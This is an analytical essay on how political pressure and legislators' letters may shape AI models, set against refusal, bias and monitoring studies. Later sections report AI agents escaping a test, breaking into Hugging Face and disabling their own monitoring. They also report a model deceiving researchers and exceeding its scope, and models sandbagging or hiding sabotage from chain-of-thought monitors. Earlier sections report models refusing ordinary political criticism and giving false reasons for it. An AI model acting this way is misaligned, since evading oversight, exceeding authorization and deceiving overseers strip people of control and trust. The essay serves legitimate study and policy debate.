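If fixes made for politicians change what a company's training rewards, its models should become gentler toward officials in general, including those who never complained. The best evidence would be the company's records, such as the training examples its engineers wrote after a legislator's letter and the instructions they gave the people who compare the models' answers. Companies don't publish these, so outsiders have to rely on what the models write.

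An outsider would have strong evidence that an official's letter made a model favor people in power if the model became more lenient toward the official soon after the official wrote to its maker, while models from companies that got no letter did not. The leniency would also have to extend to people and questions the letter didn't mention, because blocking one name wouldn't cause that. Nobody seems to have tested for all of this together. Researchers have measured how models treat foreign rulers, the companies that built them and the two American parties.

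### Flyers against kings and presidents

The most direct test of whether models protect rulers is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026). The Board rules on what people may post on Meta's platforms, and Meta funds it through an independent trust. In March 2026 it gave seven requests to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It asked for two pieces of criticism, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. It also asked for yes-or-no opinions on whether an authority had done a good job, whether to support it, and whether there were good reasons to protest against it. Finally, it asked for an argument justifying violence against the authority and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

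The Board chose five places that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each place, the targets were a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or party, and the government in general. The testers sent every request five times, in English, from Australia. Of 14,000 requests, 13,524 produced a response. Software labeled each response as a refusal or an answer, and its labels matched those of human reviewers 97% of the time.

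The models refused 34% of the requests for critical flyers and limericks about the restrictive places, but only 14% about the permissive ones. There was no such gap for opinions (41% for both groups) and almost none for violence (92% and 94%). The Board's rates for eight of the models show how much the averages hide:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
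| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The Board calls the first of these "Claude Sonnet 4" for short. One Google model has one of the wider gaps and another has none, so company policy alone doesn't explain the gap.

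For three of the models, the Board also described how they treated individual leaders. This table gives the number of protest flyers each model refused to write, out of five requests:

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump, United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III, United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
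| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdogan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| King Norodom Sihamoni, Cambodia | Not reported | 5 | 5 |

Claude sometimes explained a refusal by claiming that it never wrote such material about any political leader, although it wrote all five flyers against Trump.

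Trump's row is the most relevant to American pressure, because no official in Washington has more power over these companies. All three models wrote every flyer against him, so if pressure had made them more protective of him, it had not made them refuse these requests as of March 2026. However, counting refusals would not show whether the flyers had become milder, and the companies have since released newer models.

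### Why letters are a poor explanation

Letters from American legislators can't explain why a model protects the king of Thailand. Three other causes could explain it, but the Board didn't try to separate them.

One possible explanation is the training data, because a government that punishes criticism leaves less of it online for a model to learn from. Tang (2026), in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, describes a study published in *Nature* in May, in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. ChatGPT answered in English that it generally isn't considered one, but in Chinese that this depends on the definition of democracy. The researchers found no evidence that any government had deliberately tried to influence chatbots. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political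 issues and found that changing the language of the question shifted their positions more than any other method tested. But the Board asked everything in English, so the training data could explain its results only if it affected English answers too.

Foreign speech laws are another possible cause. Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticize the Thai king, citing lèse-majesté laws, which make insulting the monarchy a crime. Google may have trained it to respect such laws everywhere, or it may have learned from news stories that criticism of the king leads to prosecution. Its stated reason doesn't settle this, because models often give plausible but false explanations of their own behavior. The results for Taiwan fit the legal explanation badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests to criticize Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places.

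A cautious company could produce both results by training a model to avoid anything that might endanger a user or cause a diplomatic row, which would cover Taiwan as well as Thailand. Most of the models refused to write flyers more often than limericks, which is consistent with avoiding street protests. When models answered that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive governments.

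Ten places are too few to separate these causes, because China and Chile, for example, differ in much more than their speech laws. After adjusting for the model, the place and the target, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times higher for the restrictive group, but the plausible range was 2.75 to 27.

### How models treat their own makers

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested whether models are lenient toward the companies that built them, using a design that could separate the effect of letters from other causes. The study gave 206 negative news stories about seven companies (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) to 21 models, three from each company. It paired the stories with 25 prompt templates, including requests to summarize the story, judge its accuracy, say how it reflected on the chief executive, or advise a customer on whether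 to boycott the company.

Other AI models then scored each response from 1 to 5 for its tone, its substance and whether it left out damaging facts. The scoring models weren't told which model had written the response. A higher average score meant a more favorable account of the company.

A favorable score alone proves little. If Claude is gentle about a story on Anthropic, the story may be mild, or Claude may be gentle about everybody. Finke and Casper therefore compared two gaps:

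partiality = (own model on its maker − own model on other companies) − (other models on that maker − other models on other companies)

The first gap removes the effect of Claude's general gentleness, and subtracting the second removes the effect of any mildness in the stories about Anthropic. The paper's statistical model also adjusts for the judge, the prompt and the individual story. It measures partiality on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means entirely favorable answers about the AI's maker and entirely unfavorable answers about everyone else.

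xAI's models scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. Chance would produce results like these less than once in 100,000 tries. Finke and Casper found no such bias at Google, Meta or Alibaba. At each of the four partial companies the newest model was the least partial, which may be real progress or may mean that newer models are better at recognizing a test. Some Claude models did remark that a story looked like a test.

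The study shows that by comparing thousands of answers, researchers can detect a bias too small for a user to notice in any one conversation. It can't show whether the companies intended the bias, caused it by accident, or built models that developed it on their own.

### Adapting the design to officials who write letters

The same method could test whether a company's models become lenient toward officials who have sent it letters:

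1. List officials who have sent one AI company a public letter, with the dates.
2. Match each with an official who has sent none but has the same party, chamber, seniority and level of fame.
3. Collect documented negative stories about both, all from before the letter. Have people who don't know the purpose rate how serious the stories are, and drop any subject that the letter raised.
4. Give the stories, with identical prompts, to a version of the company's model from before the letter and to one from after it.
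5. Repeat this with models from companies that received no letter.
6. Have judges score the answers without knowing the model, its date or which officials had written.

The scores in this example are invented. As in *Corporate Loyalty*, 1 is harsh and 5 is lenient.

| Models | Officials | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that got the letters | Letter writers | 2.6 | 3.1 | +0.5 |
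| Company that got the letters | Matched officials | 2.6 | 2.8 | +0.2 |
| Other companies | Letter writers | 2.5 | 2.7 | +0.2 |
| Other companies | Matched officials | 2.5 | 2.6 | +0.1 |

A simple before-and-after test would report a rise of 0.5. But the company's model also became 0.2 points gentler toward officials who never wrote, which leaves 0.3. At the other companies, letter writers gained 0.1 more than their matches, perhaps because later news made them look better. The estimated effect of the letters is therefore

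(0.5 − 0.2) − (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.2

That is 5% of the scale's full range, close to the partiality that Finke and Casper measured in Anthropic's models. A study of similar size might detect it, although comparing eight averages instead of four adds noise. The number of officials also matters, because even 5,000 answers about six senators provide evidence about only those six.

Senators often write to a company because its model has just said something unusually bad. The model's next answer on that subject would probably be better even if the company did nothing, so researchers should exclude the subject when measuring the letter's effect. They should also report each company's results separately, because an average can hide opposite biases. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of bias in requests that would shift power, found little average difference between languages because the biases of individual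 models canceled out.

The design's worst weakness is that it could miss the effect critics fear most. If letters lead a company to soften its answers about all politicians, the matched officials benefit too, and subtracting their gain removes this shared benefit from the estimate. In the example, the letters could have caused some of the matched officials' 0.2 gain. A third group, such as business executives with similar scandals, would help show whether the model had become gentler toward everyone or only toward politicians.

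Researchers also need access to old models. Anyone who has kept a copy of an open-weight model can still run it, but companies retire closed models, and nobody can question them after that. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues for asking models the same questions daily or weekly and keeping the answers. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* describes one such archive, which holds more than 16 million responses from the 2024 election season.

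### Whether models have moved with Washington

Most existing measurements concern left and right. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with two political quizzes in late 2025 and compared the results with tests from 2024. Only Grok had moved noticeably to the right, while the other mainstream chatbots that answered still leaned left. One quiz recorded Grok's shift, but the other classed it as an "establishment liberal." Joel Barmettler's *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) suggests one reason for such conflicting results. The models he tested took progressive positions on abstract questions but centrist ones on concrete proposals.

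The best evidence of a shift comes from *Changing Tunes*, a study that put 200 political questions to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed mostly neutral but drifted slightly to the right, often when a company released a new version. They also became more hedged, and hedging tends to help whoever is being criticized.

This trend began before the Trump administration's pressure, although it looks like what the administration wanted. *"Turning right"?* found a rightward shift between successive versions of ChatGPT. Those versions date from 2023, when Joe Biden was president, according to ZME Science's *ChatGPT seems to be shifting to the right*. Companies may have been correcting an earlier lean to the left, or the shift may be a side effect of training for something else.

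Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, came closer to asking about power. Twice a day from September 13 to October 12, 2026, he had versions of Claude, Gemini and Mistral's chatbot score 40 actions by the last four presidential administrations. The scale ran from −5 (great long-term harm to Americans) to +5 (great benefit).

| Administration | Average score |
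|---|---|
| Obama | +2.65 |
| Biden | +2.04 |
| Trump, first term | −0.67 |
| Trump, second term | −2.95 |

Every chatbot ranked the administrations in this order, with the one in office last. This ranking is hard to reconcile with a general habit of flattering whoever is in power. It doesn't show that the scores are right, and the administration in office could have scored even lower without political pressure. Claude also helped choose the 40 actions, and the prompts named the administration responsible for each.

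Vasilyev's daily record also shows how easily a before-and-after test can mislead. On five days in September, Claude Opus 5 scored all four administrations closer to zero, then returned to normal when Anthropic released its next model. Its published system prompt hadn't changed, and Vasilyev couldn't find the cause. Mistral's scores became milder when the company moved users to a new version of its service. If a senator had written to either company just before its scores changed, the change would have looked like a response to the letter.

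Tests that use neutral wording can also miss whether a model adjusts its answers to the user's politics. Researchers found that all 21 models they evaluated did so, according to Agência FAPESP's *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (2026). A model could therefore criticize a senator to her opponents and excuse her to her supporters, while looking balanced to a researcher who reveals no opinion.

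### The companies' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both test their models for political bias. OpenAI uses about 500 prompts, and Anthropic compares how well a model helps with matching requests from opposite sides of a dispute. Brookings objects that outsiders can't tell how the companies developed these tests, whether the tests can be gamed, or whether they measure the same thing. A company that trains a model to do well on its own test may also improve the model's score by more than it reduces the model's bias.

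In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) built an outside test from pairs such as Obama and Reagan. They scored whether a model used the same tone for both and, separately, whether it was helpful. The helpfulness score is necessary because a model that hedges about everyone will look balanced. GPT-5.5 scored 38% for consistent tone and 76% for helpfulness. Grok 4.1 Fast did best among the leading models, with 47% and 88%.

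All of these tests compare the left with the right, so they wouldn't detect a model that had become softer on politicians of both parties. It would be better to compare people in office with people out of it. Researchers could use a change of party control in Congress, when the committee chairs pass from one party to the other. They could ask models about the outgoing and incoming chairs before the handover, using a fixed set of old news stories, and repeat the questions afterward. If models became gentler toward the new chairs and harsher toward the old ones, party bias couldn't easily explain it, provided that the models' treatment of members whose jobs stayed the same didn't shift in the same way.

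### The "woke AI" order as a rival cause

An executive order could also explain any political shift in models after July 2025. On July 23, President Trump signed "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," which tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means accuracy and admitting uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" means that developers don't deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers.

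The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into purchasing rules that December. New contracts must include the two principles, and agencies should add them to existing contracts where feasible. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their policies. Sellers must provide documents such as a usage policy and a summary of the model's training and risks, and they must give users a way to report biased answers. For some uses, an agency can also ask about post-training, system prompts and the results of bias tests. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. In May the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance on applying these rules to its own purchases.

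A senator's letter carries no comparable penalty. Roose reports in *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here* that when Trump signed the order, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had recently won Defense Department contracts worth as much as $200 million. The rules exempt national security systems, which may include some of that work, but encourage agencies to apply the principles to those systems too. A company could build a separate model for the government, but if it changes its main model instead, the change affects every user.

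The order also makes the effect of letters harder to test. The order reached the big American companies at the same time, so comparing them with one another removes its effect only if they all responded equally, and companies with more federal business have more reason to respond. Comparing letter writers with matched officials who didn't write helps more, because the order gives companies no reason to favor the letter writers.

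There is little evidence so far of the order's effect. Brookings tested chatbots within months of the order and found that most had not changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, refused political quiz questions far more often than its predecessor. The timing is consistent with the order having an effect, but Anthropic also had its own reasons to keep Claude out of partisan arguments. Grok's shift is better explained by Elon Musk, who had publicly promised to fix answers he disliked.

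### Whether a small fix can spread

A company that retrains a model to change a few answers for a senator may unintentionally change others. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to code, including claims that AI should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the user in the examples asked for flawed code for a class. The model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would give such answers, as well as how to write bad code.

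Political training can also change a model's results on tests it wasn't trained for. Phan and colleagues trained a small open-weight model on about 1,000 prompts to treat opposing political topics alike. Its score for consistent tone rose from 21% to 62%. In a separate test, it also began to value the lives of different racial groups more equally, though the training didn't reward this. Earlier, David Rozado trained models on partisan writing for *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024). The model trained on conservative magazines and books moved to the right on all four of his political quizzes.

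However, the changes spread unevenly across topics. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracks how post-training changes a model's opinions. One method lowered the measure of supportive answers by 0.46 on abortion but did not change it on family values. Musk has spent years trying to make Grok less left-wing, but it still gives some liberal answers.

These experiments used hundreds or thousands of training examples that all encouraged the same behavior. A fix for one senator's complaint might involve no training at all, or a few dozen examples mixed into a much larger set that rewards other things. One small fix is therefore unlikely to change how a model treats officials in general, but fixes for many complaints, carried over from one model to the next, plausibly could.

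The broader lesson a model learns from its training examples probably depends on what they have in common. If they teach it not to accuse a senator without evidence, it could stop making unfounded accusations against anyone. If they teach it to leave out a senator's real fraud conviction, it might learn to go easy on powerful people.

Researchers could cheaply test whether training a model to favor one politician makes it favor others, using three copies of an open-weight model. They would train one on 50 examples that correct false claims about a senator, another on 50 that soften true criticism of the same senator, and the third on 50 that soften true criticism of a film star. Then they would ask all three about 100 other officials. If only the copy trained to soften criticism of the senator became gentler toward those officials, that would show that such favoritism can spread. Nobody seems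 to have published such an experiment.

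## Letters about AI agents out of control, and whether pressure improves safety

In the summer and autumn of 2026, members of Congress wrote to OpenAI because its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a test and broken into another company. Unlike changing how its models describe politicians, fixing this problem would not look like appeasement. Both parties complained and OpenAI agreed that the failure was serious, so if letters and hearings can make models safer, they should have their best chance here.

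### The first letters and OpenAI's pause

On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an intruder, probably an autonomous AI agent, had gotten into its systems. On July 21, OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own. Its models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. On July 28, OpenAI disclosed that the models had also broken into accounts on other services, according to a letter that House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) posted. In that letter, dated July 31, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing.

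On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, and would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's own safety rules, its Preparedness Framework, required the slowdown.

Three days later, on August 10, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. He told them to "pause AI development" and warned that he and his Senate colleagues would act if they did not "take appropriate action now." TechSpot's *Bernie Sanders tells OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta to pause AI development* (2026) quotes the letter at length. Greg Casar and 28 other House Democrats sent OpenAI their 23 questions the same day.

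OpenAI announced a broader slowdown on August 18. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success, on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability, and does not mention any legislators.

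In *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026), TechSpot wondered how much Sanders's threat had influenced the decision. It probably had very little influence, because OpenAI seems to have started the pause before he wrote. The House Democrats' letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026) quotes Sam Altman saying in a podcast interview released on July 28 that OpenAI had "paused training." Sanders might have prolonged the hold on the largest run, but OpenAI restarted that run on August 28, 18 days after his letter. New safety and security requirements were in place by then, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

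Sam Altman may have spoken privately with Senator Mark Warner before any of the letters were sent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*, reported that the two were due to meet in the last week of July. But OpenAI wrote that it had paused its riskiest research immediately after the incident, when it had little need for a senator to point out the danger.

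The White House could also put more pressure on OpenAI than Sanders could. It had cut off two of Anthropic's models in June, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* noted that the administration was still working out rules for reviewing models before release. Such a review gives a company about to submit its most powerful model a good reason to look careful.

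Anthropic received the same letter from Sanders and didn't pause. It said its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI, which did slow down, was the company whose agents had just made the most news. That explains the difference better than the letter does, since both companies received it.

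### What OpenAI told Congress

OpenAI replied to the House Democrats on August 31, a week after their deadline. It mostly pointed to material that was already public: a conference talk, a blog post, an assessment by two outside research groups, and technical reports from other companies. Casar (2026) wrote back on September 2, calling the reply "insufficient" and listing nine matters it had left open.

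These included how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, whether the monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests, and how OpenAI had rated the models' risk before the test began. OpenAI's footnote mentioned earlier "training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but didn't describe or count them. This is Casar's account, and he had reason to be hard on the company. But he linked to OpenAI's reply, so anyone can check his account, which the public can't do for most of these exchanges.

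The outside research groups were METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI. Casar complained that OpenAI had picked them itself, given them six days of supervised access, and limited them to events between June 26 and July 13. They therefore couldn't examine what the agents had been doing since May. Casar asked for full answers by September 15.

On September 30, Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI." Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, that roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had taken part in breaking into Hugging Face, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). As the investigator, Painter knew only what OpenAI had let him see, and the senators could not question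 the company itself in public.

### Blumenthal's questions about Astra's reasoning

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Before Astra answers or acts, it reasons about the task in working notes called a "chain of thought." Monitoring software checks these notes and the model's actions for signs that it plans to cheat or to go somewhere it shouldn't. How well this works depends on how much of its planning the model writes down, which researchers call monitorability.

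A system card is the report a company publishes on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its notes and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

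Senator Richard Blumenthal sent Altman a letter on September 9 with seven questions and asked for answers by September 24. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026) dates Hawley's letter to September 9 as well, and Van Hollen's request followed on September 10. Most of Blumenthal's questions, which the Office of Sen. Blumenthal (2026) published in full, concern the incidents and the limits on the outside investigation, and two concern Astra's written reasoning.

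In one, he asked what steps OpenAI had taken to assess whether technical changes to Astra, including "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth," would affect oversight and record-keeping. A model with recurrent depth repeats part of its internal calculation before it produces the next word, so it can work longer on a problem without writing anything down. Its intermediate results are long lists of numbers that nobody can read as sentences.

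This is a good subject for a question, but OpenAI could answer Blumenthal's version by listing its tests without the results. He would have learned more by asking for numbers. For example, testers could give the monitor 1,000 records of a model at work, half of them containing sabotage that the testers arranged. They could then report, for both Sol and Astra, what share of the sabotage the monitor caught and how many honest records it flagged by mistake. Repeating the test with the notes hidden would also show how much the notes help.

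A senator would have to trust the company on such figures, but an outside group with access to both models could check them. Blumenthal signed as a senator, without mentioning a committee, so the law against lying in a committee's investigation might not apply to the company's reply.

In the other question, Blumenthal asked why OpenAI, weeks after its agents had evaded accountability, had released a model it knew was better at doing so. OpenAI could answer, but nobody could check whether the motive it gave was the real one. He also wrote that OpenAI had acknowledged Astra was "more prone to attempting to evade monitoring." OpenAI's summary in the system card mostly describes what Astra could do when instructed to evade monitors, which doesn't show that it was more inclined to try. The summary adds that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security restrictions.

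OpenAI had published more or less that defense before Blumenthal asked. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehavior about half as often as Sol. This is encouraging, but a monitor can miss misbehavior. The following numbers, for 100,000 tasks, are invented.

| | Earlier model | New model that behaves better | New model that hides better |
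|---|---|---|---|
| Serious misbehavior | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Share the monitor catches | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Flags | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Misbehavior nobody notices | 20 | 10 | 60 |

Both new models draw half as many flags as the earlier one, but unnoticed misbehavior halves in the model that behaves better and triples in the model that hides better. OpenAI's monitors check actions as well as notes, and actions are harder to disguise, so the actual situation is probably closer to that of the better-behaved model. This can't be confirmed from the number of flags without knowing what share of misbehavior the monitors catch.

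OpenAI revised two parts of the system card on September 9, the day Blumenthal wrote. It explained which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model, and added that not observing failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings. It also rewrote the section on "metagaming," which is when a model reasons in its notes about how somebody will grade or monitor it. The new version puts more emphasis on OpenAI being able to count metagaming only when the model wrote it down. OpenAI also removed a comparison chart to reduce confusion and added examples of the model's reasoning.

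These edits relate to Blumenthal's concerns, but his letter probably didn't cause them, because a company would struggle to rewrite two technical sections within hours of receiving an email. Safety researchers had already warned publicly about Astra's design, and Blumenthal cites them. Their warnings probably reached OpenAI and the senator separately. It isn't clear whether OpenAI ever answered his seven questions.

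### GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's delay

On Monday, September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that during internal testing, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said it canceled the release because the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*).

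The news came two days before Hawley's hearing on rogue agents, so OpenAI had a reason to want it out that week. There is less evidence linking Congress to the decision itself. Sanders had asked OpenAI to stop everything, but none of the September letters mentions GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had also just promoted GPT-6 Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. Regardless of what senators thought, it would have had trouble selling business customers a successor that exceeded that scope and gave false accounts of what it had done.

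On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy. He wrote that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

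On November 25, five days earlier, Senators Mark Kelly, Brian Schatz, Chris Van Hollen and Sanders had called for immediate action on AI. They were responding to reports that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic feared their most powerful models could not be released safely, according to *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic had probably decided to reschedule its training before the senators' call, since it had meant to start in November and five days is a short time to reschedule one of the company's largest projects.

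Sanders asked Anthropic to pause in August, without success. By November, the Democrats had won both chambers, which gave his demand more weight. But *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei's November essay was the second part of one he published in September, which called for slower AI development. After publishing the first part, he would have looked bad if he had carried on as usual.

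Amodei's essay is partly a proposal for legislation. Its principles include outside testing and independent evaluators with the same access as employees (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company that asks lawmakers to slow everybody down is more convincing if it has slowed itself down first. In this case, the influence may have run from the company toward Congress.

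By the tests used earlier for Meta and Grok, none of these decisions has more than a weak link to a particular letter.

### Three premises

A letter can fail to cause any single decision and still add to a general pressure that makes companies more careful. The argument that such pressure improves safety has three premises:

1. Attention makes failures costlier for the company.
2. A real repair is the cheapest lasting way to avoid that cost.
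3. Outsiders can tell a repair from concealment.

If all of these are true, a company that cares only about money will still make its models safer.

The first premise is well supported for failures that become public. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI faced letters from both chambers, a Senate hearing and a lawsuit. The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued on September 29, asking a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the suit meritless. At the hearing the next day, Hawley proposed making AI companies liable for the damage their systems cause.

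But a failure that nobody hears about costs a company nothing in Washington. The expected cost is

*n* × *p* × *K*

where *n* is the number of failures, *p* is the chance that each one becomes public, and *K* is what a public failure costs. Suppose a company has ten failures a year, half of them become public, and each public one costs $20 million. The expected cost is $100 million. If pressure from Congress doubles *K*, the cost rises to $200 million, and the company can bring it back to $100 million either by halving its failures or by halving the share that anyone finds out about. Attention alone rewards both equally.

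A company's control over *p* depends on where the failure happens. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it five days before OpenAI came forward, so OpenAI could not have kept it quiet. Outside researchers also found nearly 20,000 posts from OpenAI's agents on an abandoned German website. Outsiders would not see an agent misbehaving inside the company's own network. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried at the hearing that companies may never report many incidents. Blumenthal quoted an OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while."

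The second premise, which looked doubtful for chatbots, is more plausible for agents. A company can satisfy a senator's complaint about a chatbot by adding a filter, but an agent can do damage in thousands of ways that no list of forbidden words covers. OpenAI's alternative to a better-behaved model is to monitor the model constantly, which it estimates takes about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. If that activity cost $1 billion a year, the monitoring would cost $200 million. If better training let OpenAI safely halve the monitoring, it would save $100 million a year, so training that cost $150 million would pay for itself in 18 months. Less monitoring would also mean fewer interruptions for customers who have done nothing wrong.

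There is some evidence that OpenAI made a repair. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack and planted off-limits targets around them. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after the targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but the test was closely modeled on the incident that had drawn the complaints. A few weeks later, the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, fell short on the same general property, so whatever OpenAI had repaired did not carry over reliably.

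Some problems have no known fix. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, told the senators that researchers have no reliable way to monitor a model whose reasoning humans can't read. A company under pressure over such a problem can only delay the model or play the problem down, and delaying puts it at a disadvantage if rivals keep going. The Next Web noted that Anthropic had once pledged to pause in similar circumstances but backed away from that pledge in February, arguing that a pause by one company would leave the world less safe. Senator Joni Ernst made the same point about countries at the hearing: "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause."

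The third premise is the weakest. The invented table shows how two very different models can produce the same number of flags. To tell them apart, an investigator needs records of what the model did, separate from its own account, and tests that the company hasn't trained on. OpenAI's planted targets meet the first requirement, because a computer can record whether the model touched them. But a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in actual use, and OpenAI lists this among the limits of its results.

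The House Democrats asked OpenAI to publish its logs, but it didn't. It may have had good reasons, since the logs could contain stolen data or describe security flaws that other companies haven't fixed. Those reasons don't explain why supervised investigators could examine only 18 days of a problem that began in May.

### Punishing the companies that disclose

A strong objection to this kind of pressure is that it falls on companies that disclose problems, which gives other companies a reason to disclose less. By August 10, three large AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta) had admitted that their agents had broken loose in tests. Sanders sent his letter to those three but not to Google, which builds some of the most capable models in the world. Blumenthal based his complaint about Astra's monitorability on OpenAI's own admission, and Hawley accused OpenAI of leaving important details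 out of a technical report that it had chosen to publish, according to CyberScoop. If OpenAI had published neither document, both senators would have had less to write about.

The best reply is that OpenAI kept disclosing problems after the first letters. It published its report on the incident on August 26 and reported Astra's lower monitorability a week later. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Casar had complained in September that OpenAI wouldn't describe its incidents from those two months, and Blumenthal had asked for a list, so the October disclosures gave them part of what they wanted. On October 20 OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents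 disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

The letters may not deserve much of the credit for OpenAI's disclosures. Reporters and independent researchers were uncovering incidents at the same time, and a company that expects exposure does better to disclose first. The evidence also covers only one company over about three months, and nobody outside knows what it withheld. Still, OpenAI kept disclosing incidents, and it should have been among the first to stop if letters made companies less open.

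Legislators could reduce the penalty for disclosing incidents without a new law by sending the same questions to every large developer, including those that have disclosed nothing. A company with no incidents to report could then explain how it looked for them.

### Warning signs that disappear

A second objection is that companies might alter the notes through training. Suppose OpenAI penalized a model in training whenever its notes mentioned cheating. The model could avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not mentioning it, and the second may well be easier to learn. If the model learned to hide its cheating, its notes would look clean, and a monitor that relied on them would catch less of it than before.

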